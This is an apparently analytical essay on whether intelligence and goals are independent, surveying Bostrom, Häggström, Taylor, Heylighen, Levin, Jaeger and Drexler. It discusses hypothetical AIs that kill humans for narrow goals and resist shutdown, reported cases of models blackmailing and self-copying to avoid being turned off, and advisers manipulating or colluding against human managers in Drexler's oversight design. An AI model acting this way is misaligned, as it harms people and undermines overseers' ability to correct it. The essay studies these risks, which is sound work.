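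They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it must mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. A program that plays superhuman chess doesn't escape human control, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology matter too. In the second premise, "intelligence" must mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

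Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a superintelligence should be even better at this. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful, because the machine may be unable to go beyond its narrow task. They illustrate the problem with a vastly improved AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to conclude that it can't win if someone switches it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

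In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a superintelligent machine needn't abandon its final goal when it reflects on it. He accepts that the machine could reflect in this way, since people can. But to decide whether another goal is better, it needs a standard, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a machine that wants to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips. The answer is usually its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

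There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and reads its program. The captor threatens to destroy the paperclip maker, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip maker agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it serves its old goal by adopting the new one.

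Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. The program can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, just as it can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought about killing everyone is false, and a very intelligent machine is good at rejecting false thoughts.

This is a good answer to the charge that the argument depends on a double meaning. A machine could have general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and still keep them. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples also suggests this. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which objectives matter and may decide to lose a battle. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so her wider thinking still serves a goal she hasn't questioned.

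Häggström's answer is weaker as a prediction because he assumes that the machine has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. People don't seem to be like that, and he suspects this is why we can change our minds about what to live for. A machine with several conflicting motives might also change what it pursues after thinking about it. He also admits that his reasoning has "a bit of circularity to it". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't realize that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal was never simply to make paperclips. In that reply he assumes that a final goal can survive any amount of insight, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

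### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Some philosophers think that enough insight would change a machine's goals. According to moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants. If that's true, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that it's wrong to kill people for paperclips, and stop. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that all agents must respect every other agent's rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong mentions a researcher who took this argument as a starting point for thinking about AI morality.

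Häggström points out that the objection from moral realism works only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and all three parts are controversial in philosophy. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually reject the last part, arguing that an agent can know a moral truth without caring about it. The Go program could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with less pleasure on balance, and still prefer to win at Go.

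A moral realist could reply that a machine that isn't moved by the wrongness of killing hasn't really understood it, and has only learned what people call wrong. Bostrom had already suggested that a machine might lack some ability that full moral understanding requires and still be excellent at planning. This seems enough to save the thesis. To outwit people, a machine has to predict what they will consider wrong and how they will react, and it could do that without understanding what makes things wrong. The realist would need to show that a machine without moral understanding would also be worse at prediction or planning.

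Even if the Tall Order were true, we might not be safe. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that followed it might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. Müller and Cannon also see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that reflection might lead machines to one of several stable sets of goals. The goals a machine ended up with would then depend partly on the goals it started with, so its designers would have to choose those initial goals carefully.

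### Russell, Mitchell and the climate machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do this by getting rid of all human beings. Mitchell (2019), also a computer scientist, thinks in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* that this machine makes no sense. It is supposed to be much better than any human at almost everything, including general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks ordinary common sense. Mitchell argues that human intelligence is strongly integrated and can't easily be separated from our emotions, desires and sense of self. She expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. In her view, nobody could simply insert its goals, because they would develop along with its intelligence as it became part of human society. Its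 values and social judgement would restrain it from pursuing any one goal too far.

Russell had answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks the month before. Brooks thought that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied that the program may well understand them. But if the people who set its goal left out something they value, the program has no reason to treat its loss as a problem. He also compared the program to a self-driving car, which won't start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 just because its driving has improved.

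This dispute is partly about what "intelligent" means. We could follow Mitchell and say that a machine that kills everyone to reduce carbon dioxide isn't intelligent, but that wouldn't prevent the deaths. The more important question is whether a machine without human values could be competent enough to kill everyone. Mitchell believes that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and values, though she says she can't prove it. Her evidence, like Aaronson's, is limited because it all comes from human beings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers a more developed argument that intelligence depends on values. Russell's car doesn't settle the matter either, because a car's destination is a separate entry in its software, while social skill may be much harder to separate from caring about people.

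"Common sense" can mean knowing what people want or being inclined to go along with it. The climate machine would need plenty of this knowledge, if only to foresee that people would fight back. Russell's argument requires only that the machine could lack the inclination. He seems to be right that this is possible, since a good con artist knows exactly what the victim wants but isn't inclined to go along with it.

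### Do minds divide into beliefs and values?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that minds don't divide neatly into goals and intelligence, though everyone discussed so far has talked as if they do. She rejects the idea that final goals all converge as intelligence increases. But she also rejects Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that combining high intelligence with a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. She calls intelligence and values "oblique", like lines that meet at a slant, because she thinks they are neither independent nor the same.

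Taylor thinks that the strong form implies something about the length of the shortest program for an agent, which we can write as

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

where K is program length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and c is a constant. But a goal might reuse parts that the mind already has. A mind that understands the world by looking for certain mathematical structures would need little extra code to value those structures. The whole program would then be shorter than the sum. If we weight programs by simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, saving just 10 bits makes a combination about 1,000 times more probable. Some pairings of intelligence and goals would therefore be much more natural than others.

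She also argues that learning more about the world disturbs an agent's existing goals, because the agent has to express them in terms of what it thinks exists. If you discover that a house has more rooms than you believed, and that they connect differently, there may be no exact way to match your old map to the new one. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips may have to decide, after learning much better physics, which arrangements of matter still count as paperclips. Bostrom noted in a footnote that an agent might have to translate its goals when its picture of the world changes, but he didn't treat this as a serious difficulty. If Taylor is right that no translation is fully satisfactory, even an agent that wants to preserve its goals may not know what preserving them would mean.

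She also argues that we can't tell from an agent's behaviour which part of it comes from the agent's beliefs and which from its values. The table shows two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers after the first row show how good each outcome would be for them.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Carries umbrella, rain | 8 | 4 |
| Carries umbrella, dry | 4 | 4 |
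| Leaves umbrella, rain | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves umbrella, dry | 10 | 10 |
| Average result of carrying it | 6 | 4 |
| Average result of leaving it | 5 | 3⅓ |

Compared with Ann, Ben gives rain twice the odds but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. His averages are all two-thirds of hers, so they will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, we should expect values to change too. This doesn't follow, because the example only shows that an observer can't tell from Ann's and Ben's choices what each believes and values. A program could store its probabilities and its values in separate files. Taylor considers this argument weaker than another, which is about computation. Consistent probabilities and preferences take a great deal of it in a complex world, so simple agents can't have them. Agents may need them to become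 highly intelligent, so the form of an agent's values depends on how intelligent it is.

She is more convincing about human beings. Language and reflection change what people want, and she doubts that the brain has a separate part where values stay fixed. That makes it harder to say which human values a machine should share.

In the comments below the post, one reader argued that Yudkowsky's weaker thesis, that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, holds despite her arguments as long as the goal is coherent and fits the world as it is. Another said that researchers' failure to find a good way to translate goals from one picture of the world to another is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor herself thinks paperclip maximisers seem possible, so she leaves Bostrom's claim about what could exist in principle mostly intact. Her arguments count mainly against treating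 goals as a separate part that a developer could set without affecting anything else.

### From possible to likely

Critics complain that people often use the orthogonality thesis as a reason to expect dangerous machines. The thesis is about what could exist, and as the comparison with height and weight showed, we can infer little from that about what is common. Bostrom's thesis could be true whether 999 out of every 1,000 superintelligent machines turned out to be kind or only one.

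Bostrom's footnote about practical difficulty shows that he understood this, but parts of his paper encourage the confusion. He describes intelligence and goals as axes along which agents can "freely vary", which sounds like a claim that they are uncorrelated. He also says that a machine that only wants digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about practice, and he gives little support for it beyond the simplicity of the goal. Armstrong similarly moves from saying that agents with almost any goal can exist to saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. A reader could easily take this to mean that all goals are about equally likely.

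Russell makes a more practical argument that engineers can take the thesis as given, because reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal. This shows that developers can train a system towards any goal they can measure, but not that the trained system will have that goal, since a system doesn't necessarily end up pursuing its reward. Efficiency may also make some combinations of intelligence and goals rarer than others. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that full generality is too inefficient to be the default, so different designs will give up different amounts of it. If so, the most common systems may be specialists that can't easily switch to a new goal.

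The thesis is still useful because it removes one reason for feeling safe. A machine's great intelligence doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses this point to argue that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a machine, that it won't. But what counts as "most" depends on how we weight the possible goals, just as an agent's score in Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the weights. For real machines, the weights come from what developers want and what training produces, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for hard tasks produces goals that nobody intended. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years in the region of 10%, but he bases that estimate on a whole book of other arguments.

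## Heylighen's argument that intelligence depends on values

In August 2026 Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued for a view of general intelligence close to Mitchell's. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that an intelligent system uses values to decide what deserves its attention, and that without them it would have far too much to think about. He starts with living things and later turns to machines.

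### From staying alive to having values

Heylighen uses autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production", to explain why a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water but a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own proteins, membranes and cells out of what it takes in, and it dies if this stops. Some things therefore help it survive and others threaten it. Heylighen thinks all value began with this distinction.

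An animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry can't learn from the mistake, so natural selection has favoured animals whose sense of taste makes them spit out bitter fruit. Donald Campbell, who founded the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they reject a bad choice before natural selection eliminates the animal that made it. They aren't perfect, since some sweet fruit is poisonous too, but evolution removes animals that keep making the same mistake, and it adds newer selectors to the old ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can see the bush and imagine the pain can avoid touching it. Even a bacterium has a simple selector that makes it change direction when the food around it gets scarcer.

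Vicarious selectors also affect what an animal notices. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly filters out the neutral background. A foul smell is both unpleasant and a kind of prediction that eating the thing will make you ill. Heylighen concludes that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice. He uses "values" for any systematic preference, including both a taste for sugar and a belief in fairness. This broad usage matters when he applies the argument to machines.

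### The size of the frame problem

A mind with no sense of what matters would have to consider everything. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Heylighen explains it by counting the possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to examine. A chatbot writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers to choose from.

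Even much smaller problems are unmanageable. Suppose a plan has 10 options at each step and a computer can evaluate a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) plans a second. The first row of the table shows how long it would take to check every plan. The other rows show what happens if a filter immediately discards most of the options at each step.

| Options left at each step | Plans of 20 steps | Time to check them | Plans of 30 steps | Time to check them |
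|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | about 3 years | 10<sup>30</sup> | about 32 billion years |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 95 seconds | 9.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 30 years |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.003 seconds | 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | about 3½ minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | a millionth of a second | 1.1 billion | a thousandth of a second |

Thirty-two billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster would hardly help, because in the same time it could only handle plans three steps longer. Discarding options helps a great deal, but the filter has to be good. If it keeps the right option 99% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 74% chance of keeping the best 30-step plan. At 90%, the chance falls to 4%. Losing the best plan matters less when a problem has more than one good solution, as many real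 problems do.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a deeper difficulty. The table starts with ten options already listed, but real situations don't come with a list. To make one, we need to know what is relevant. Working that out also involves an unlimited number of considerations, so we would first need to know which of those are relevant, and so on. Reasoning faster can't solve this problem. Something has to pick out what matters before the reasoning starts, and Heylighen thinks values do this.

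### Does relevance require human values?

The chess example poses a problem for Heylighen's argument, because programs beat people at chess without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. A program can learn from many games which positions tend to lead to a win, and then look further only at moves that lead to promising positions. This gives it a sense of relevance, but one that serves only the goal of winning and includes nothing about fairness or the opponent's feelings.

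Heylighen calls such rules of thumb heuristics and points out that most work only for one kind of problem, as chess strategies do. Almost the only general one is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly moving to whichever nearby option looks best. It requires some way to judge each step as well as the final result, and he counts this as a value system. By that standard, the chess program's scores for positions are also a value system. He even describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. The frame problem therefore shows that an intelligent system needs some learned way of judging which steps are promising, but not that these judgements have to include concern for human life.

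A tiger is an even clearer example. It has a rich set of evolved values and quickly notices whatever is relevant to catching a deer, but it doesn't value the deer's welfare. Heylighen himself says natural selection promotes selfishness. So even if he is right that intelligence requires values, they could be values we would find horrifying.

Heylighen has another argument against machines with a single overriding goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker. Our motives often conflict. We eat freely when we are hungry and remember our diet when we aren't, and the crack of a twig can make us flee something we were approaching. Heylighen thinks these conflicts keep us adaptable and stop us from taking any one aim to extremes. A machine that cared only about paperclips would lose this protection and, he argues, much of its intelligence. If it tried to remove every possible obstacle, it would have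 to consider an endless list of things, including hurricanes, termites, rust, nesting birds and how its solutions affect each other. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust.

This is a fair objection to Häggström's picture of a machine that judges everything by one clear final goal. But on Heylighen's account, an animal's many selectors all developed as stand-ins for one thing, its fitness. A machine could likewise have thousands of local preferences that together lead to more paperclips. Heylighen shows that perfect optimisation is impossible, but a machine could be dangerous without it. A construction company can't list everything that might delay a building, but it finishes buildings anyway by preparing for the likely problems and reacting to the rest. A machine could gain a great deal of power in the same way, without removing every obstacle.

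### Borrowed values and no drives

According to Heylighen, language models avoid the frame problem because they learn what is relevant from human writing. A model builds its answer a few words at a time, each time choosing a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, rather than comparing all 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. Part of its design, called attention, gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one.

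The people who wrote the training texts had values, so a plausible continuation is usually acceptable. After "Killing innocent people is", a language model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen imagines asking a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He says the design might use new materials, but there is no chance that it would use human flesh, unless perhaps the model had been trained on commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together.

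This explains why a model's answers are decent by default, but which answer is plausible depends on the request. Human writing includes crime novels and histories of war, so if a criminal asks for a blackmail note, the plausible continuation is a blackmail note. Heylighen recognises this danger, and he also worries that a model might try to help a user who is about to be fired by looking for material to blackmail the boss. To prevent such things he relies on guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse some requests, but he admits that people may get around them. If a model's knowledge couldn't be separated from good values, nobody would need guardrails. His evidence therefore counts against the claim that ability and goals vary independently in the systems people build, but not against Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

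Heylighen also holds that language models have no drives of their own. If the electricity fails, a model stops and does nothing to restore it. Developers select models for usefulness rather than survival, so he expects them to flatter their users, not dominate them. He calls language models "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from somebody else, whereas people are "autotelic" and can choose their own.

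In Heylighen's view, a language model already has values that steer it away from some ends, but it has no goal until someone gives it one. This combination is unusual, and almost the reverse of the hired-chemist picture that many people who worry about AI have in mind.

If language models are intelligent, as Heylighen says, something can be intelligent without having to keep itself alive, which limits what his biological argument can show. Autopoiesis may explain how values first arose, but a machine can apparently copy them from living creatures.

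A model without a survival drive might still resist being switched off, because staying on could help it achieve another goal. Heylighen replies that a model chooses intermediate steps because they are plausible in context, not just because they would lead to the goal. This claim describes how today's models behave, so researchers can test it, and further training could make it false.

If AI agents start to copy themselves with variations, however, Heylighen expects the versions that spread best to become more common, and he thinks they might compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the ability to replicate. The engineer Eric Drexler uses evolution to support the opposite view of intelligence. He argues that it comes with goals in animals only because animals evolved.

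### Levin's goals of different sizes

The biologist Michael Levin also ties intelligence to goals, but he doesn't require a system to be alive. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. One of their examples is a flatworm in a solution of barium. Its head degenerates, but the worm soon grows a new head that can tolerate barium by increasing the activity of only a handful of genes. They consider this problem-solving because the worm reaches its usual shape despite a threat that is new to it.

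Levin compares minds by the size of the goals they can pursue. He calls the region of space and time that those goals cover a "cognitive light cone". In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he plots it on a diagram of space against time, which he intends to cover both engineered and evolved agents. He applies the same idea to cancer in *The Space Of Possible Minds*. When cells in an organ stop communicating with their neighbours, they start to treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. Levin says the cells now have smaller selves and pursue the goals of a single cell, but are no more selfish than before.

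We can tell little from a goal's size about whether it is good. A dictator planning decades of conquest may have a larger light cone than a nurse looking after one patient tonight. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) interprets the cone as an agent's capacity for care, which brings Levin's account closer to Heylighen's, but the dictator could still care about something very large and very cruel.

Some of the biology Levin describes suggests that an ability can serve a different goal, and Levin and Resnik count openness to a change of goal as a sign of intelligence. A simple electrical pattern can make cells elsewhere in a frog's body build a whole eye. The signal doesn't specify how to build it, and the cells sometimes recruit untouched neighbours to help. So in frogs the same cellular skill can serve more than one end, though it always serves some end, like the hired chemist's skill. The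 range of ends may be narrow, because frogs already grow eyes and the experiment doesn't show that their cells would build whatever an experimenter wanted.

Levin sets a low threshold for having a goal. Levin and Resnik count a thermostat as an agent because it keeps correcting the temperature, but they don't count a lump of granite as one. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin defends the low threshold by arguing that our own goals must have evolved from very simple ones, and that a feedback circuit like a thermostat's is a good candidate for the simplest. This is reasonable as a theory of how goals originated, but an ordinary thermostat will never find another way to heat the house if the boiler breaks. Anyone trying to predict a machine's behaviour needs to know whether it can find another way to reach its goal when the usual one fails.

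On this account, computer programs and robots can be agents. Levin and Resnik want researchers to find out what kind of agent a system is by interfering with it and seeing how it responds, because they don't think observation alone or philosophical argument can settle the question. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin calls it premature to say where any particular current AI system belongs on the spectrum of minds. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he says he isn't claiming that today's systems use the processes of self-construction behind agency in living things. He describes the parts of a computer as reliable but low in agency, whereas the cells, tissues and organs in our bodies each pursue their own goals.

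### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, starts from autopoiesis as Heylighen does, but he denies that today's AI is intelligent. He draws on enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves. A cell makes proteins, some of which maintain the conditions that new ones need to fold into working shapes. Its basic goal of staying alive therefore comes from its own organisation. A program gets its objective, data and hardware from people, who can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. He doesn't think a robot body would change this, because people would still have to supply the sensors and motors. He considers "AI agent" a misnomer and thinks we should call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

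Jaeger and Heylighen also disagree about the frame problem. Heylighen thinks that language models get around it, but Jaeger thinks that algorithms never face it. He says that they operate in a "small world" of code and formatted data, where every problem is already well defined. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. This distinction explains why programs do so well at chess and Go, but it is less convincing for a language model that gives useful advice to a parent who only knows that something is wrong with her son. Jaeger could reply that all the meaning comes from the parent and from the people who wrote the training texts, but the parent didn't pick out which details mattered.

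Jaeger's conclusion also depends on his definition of general intelligence. He lists seven components, one of which is setting and adjusting one's own goals, so anything that can't do this lacks general intelligence by definition. He accepts that reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning can be formalized, and that algorithms outperform people at many tasks. Defenders of the tool view could use "intelligence" for those abilities and agree with most of what he says about machines. He also agrees with them about policy, since he thinks we should worry about how people use AI tools and not about machines with aims of their own.

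That advice doesn't follow from his argument about where goals come from. A system that can pursue a goal around obstacles can do harm whether or not the goal is its own. A homing missile, for example, gets its target entirely from outside, and it can still kill the people in an aircraft.

Suppose someone asks an AI system to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The airline's website is down, so the system books through a travel agency. By Levin and Resnik's definition, finding another way to the same result is evidence that the system is pursuing a goal. Heylighen would say that the goal belongs to the traveller, and Jaeger would add that the system is only a tool and doesn't act at all. All four could still agree about what the system will do if the agency's website fails too. They would disagree more about what it does when nobody has asked it for anything. Heylighen and Jaeger would expect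 today's systems to do nothing, whereas Levin would want to run experiments before answering.

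## Drexler's proposal for intelligence without goals of its own

Like Heylighen and Jaeger, Eric Drexler, the engineer who traces animals' goals to evolution, expects an AI system to do nothing until someone gives it a task. They were describing today's systems, but Drexler thinks the same could be true of machines far more intelligent than people. He made the case at length in 2019, while he worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

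### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the usual picture of superintelligence as one mind that chooses whatever actions best achieve its goal. He says this picture comes from an idealised model of human decision-makers, and he prefers to focus on what AI systems do, which is provide services. A service is a task done for a client, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability, so nobody has to build them all into one machine. General intelligence, understood as the power to develop new abilities, becomes the service of developing new services. Drexler calls the complete range "comprehensive AI services". Some clients will want agents, and developers can supply them, but agents are one product among many and play no special part in producing the others.

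Drexler treats AI research in the same way, pointing out that it is a set of separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, designing chips and testing products. If machines can eventually take over any human task, they can take over these, and progress will speed up even if no machine ever alters itself. People have imagined since the 1960s that progress could run away once a machine could design better machines, but they usually picture a machine that rewrites itself.

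One of Drexler's main examples is translation. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about all of them, but its goal would still be to translate the sentence it was given. Acquiring more computers or preventing a shutdown would not help it do that, and Drexler expects developers who train for efficiency to remove such distractions. He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. If great intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve small goals that take only seconds to complete, and a system with such a goal has little use for self-preservation.

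The inference is sound, and Bostrom himself had tied self-preservation to goals that extend into the future. It shows that a superintelligent translator without ambitions could exist, but not that firms will mostly build such systems. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. He also concedes that an economy of AI services would keep gathering resources and improving its technology, as today's economy does, but he doesn't think this would give it a will, any more than an ecosystem has one.

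### A resource, not an entity

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his later essays, Drexler writes, "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He explains this claim in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*. Some models solve geometry problems and others design proteins. Developers can copy each one, run it millions of times on thousands of machines, and connect it to others. Drexler thinks all this involves plenty of intelligence without an intelligent being.

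Drexler also separates learning from doing. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and adults intelligent because of what they can already do. An expert with amnesia might still solve hard problems while learning nothing new. Healthy people learn and act at the same time, but AI developers usually train a model first and then release a fixed version. He thinks this makes real systems easier to manage than the self-modifying machines people worry about, because developers can test a version before release and know it won't change itself afterwards.

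A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complained that Drexler's writing relies on big metaphors without ever explaining a mechanism. The complaint is partly fair here, because calling intelligence a resource describes what people can do with it but doesn't settle what it might do by itself. A company's workforce is also a resource, and everyone in it has goals. Having millions of copies of a model doesn't guarantee variety either, because they all have the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If the model has a bad tendency, all the copies probably have it.

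Drexler also uses the word "orthogonal" for two different claims. In 2019 he used Bostrom's thesis to argue that great intelligence could serve small goals, which requires only that intelligence be separable from particular ends. He later wrote that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, so a system could be highly intelligent without autonomous goals. That doesn't follow from Bostrom's thesis, which would still hold if every intelligent machine resembled the hired chemist. Drexler needs another argument to show that intelligence is separable from having ends at all.

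### What evolution selects and what training selects

In November 2025, Drexler argued in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that we expect intelligent machines to have drives because every intelligence we have known came from evolution. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*.

Evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so every ability an animal has exists because it helped the animal's ancestors survive and breed, or came along with something that did. Training instead selects parameters that do well at tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, and researchers keep the designs and methods that give useful results. When a version does badly, its errors still guide the next adjustment. Training never scores a model on whether it keeps itself running.

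A machine can therefore do without many things that an organism needs. People can copy it, update it or leave it switched off for a month, and it never has to act unprompted. Drexler calls the default result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. Unlike a handbook, such a system pursues the client's goal while it works, but it wants nothing for itself and has no plans beyond the task. In the revised essay, Drexler states outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and he has admitted that his original title left out important qualifications.

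This is a good explanation of why a machine needn't fear death as an animal does. But training can teach a system things that aren't in its objective. Suppose a developer trains a robot to deliver parcels and scores it only on deliveries. A robot that falls downstairs delivers nothing, so it learns to avoid stairs. If being switched off also interrupted deliveries during training, it might learn to avoid that too. This point is narrower than Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about training for hard tasks. Drexler replies in a note that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. That seems right about what happens between games, but during a game the system may still learn to protect whatever it needs to win.

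Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and company, cattle for docility and milk, and horses for strength, and these traits generally made the animals less fit for life in the wild. In the same way, developers and customers keep the AI systems that are useful and pleasant. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to the opposing argument from Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. Writing for Human Progress, Boudry summarises their view that AI development so far looks much more like domestication, and that selfish instincts would appear only if people let AI evolve blindly.

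Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, because breeders started with wild animals and never removed all their drives. A bull can still kill a farmer. Language models have a similar inheritance. *The Resource Frame* acknowledges that models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and often wanted power, so they pick up those patterns and may act on them when the context calls for it. Drexler calls this mimicry and thinks it matters less than an animal's drives, because learned patterns depend on context and further training can change them.

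Drexler distinguishes the foundational drives of animals from the "contingent agency" that AI systems can have. An animal's drives are foundational because survival and reproduction shaped everything else about it. Contingent agency arises from particular choices, such as letting a system learn by acting in the world, building software that maintains a goal, or setting a system to maximise profit. Engineers and governments can influence those choices, whereas a foundational drive would be much harder to remove.

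When someone forwarded the 2025 essay to a mailing list, John Clark replied that he was surprised Drexler was still making the argument. Clark wrote that AI systems had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off and had copied themselves to other servers. Drexler can attribute such cases to mimicry or to a particular set-up, though the harm to the person being blackmailed would be much the same. But he risks explaining away any behaviour in this way. His account is useful only if it makes predictions, and it seems to predict that the behaviour will vary a great deal with context and that modest retraining will remove it. If self-preservation persisted across many contexts and survived attempts to train it away, the claim that it was contingent would offer little reassurance.

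Drexler believes the burden of proof is on his opponents, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some ways of building AI avoid this. That is true if they claim that danger is inevitable. But most people who fear advanced AI need only a much weaker claim, since one dangerous system might be enough to cause the harm they fear, and the existence of a safe design doesn't prevent anyone from building an unsafe one.

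### Four roles in building a lunar lander

Drexler's design copies the way people already run large projects. It separates planning, choosing, acting and checking. He points out that organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although nobody involved understood everything. Suppose a space agency wants a lander to carry cargo to the Moon's south pole.

Several AI systems propose competing designs for a lander. Some ask the engineers what they want and turn the answers into technical specifications, while others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. Other AI systems look for flaws. The agency's managers then choose a design, with AI advisers to explain the trade-offs, or reject them all and ask for more. Specialised systems each do part of the work, with their own budgets and limited authority, so the one designing the fuel tank can't order an engine. Others monitor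 the results, and the managers revise the plan if, for example, the tank is too heavy.

Drexler's proposal limits the systems' authority and resources but not their intelligence. He stresses that systems with separate tasks don't need separate abilities, and he thinks smarter systems would do better in every role. He also thinks the arrangement avoids the well-known problem that an agent committed to a plan has a reason to resist correction. Under his proposal, a plan is only a document until the managers approve it, and it includes dates for its own revision.

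An adviser could still manipulate the managers. Suppose an extra round of tests would raise the chance of a safe landing by 10 percentage points. An honest report persuades managers to pay for the tests half the time, and an alarming one persuades them 90% of the time. If developers train the adviser on how missions turn out, an honest report raises the chance of a safe landing by an average of 5 points and an alarming one by 9, so the adviser learns to alarm people. Drexler would instead score the advice on what would happen if managers followed it. Both reports then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. The developers do have to compare reports on the same missions. If they averaged only over the missions where managers agreed to the tests, the adviser could improve its score by talking managers out of tests on missions where the tests would help less.

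The planners, critics and monitors might also collude against the managers. Drexler considers this unlikely if there are many of them, with different histories, opposing jobs and no memory of earlier projects. But he says similarity makes collusion easier, and a space agency might find it cheapest to rent one company's model for every role. The planner and its critic would then have had the same training, so the critic might miss the same flaws as the planner.

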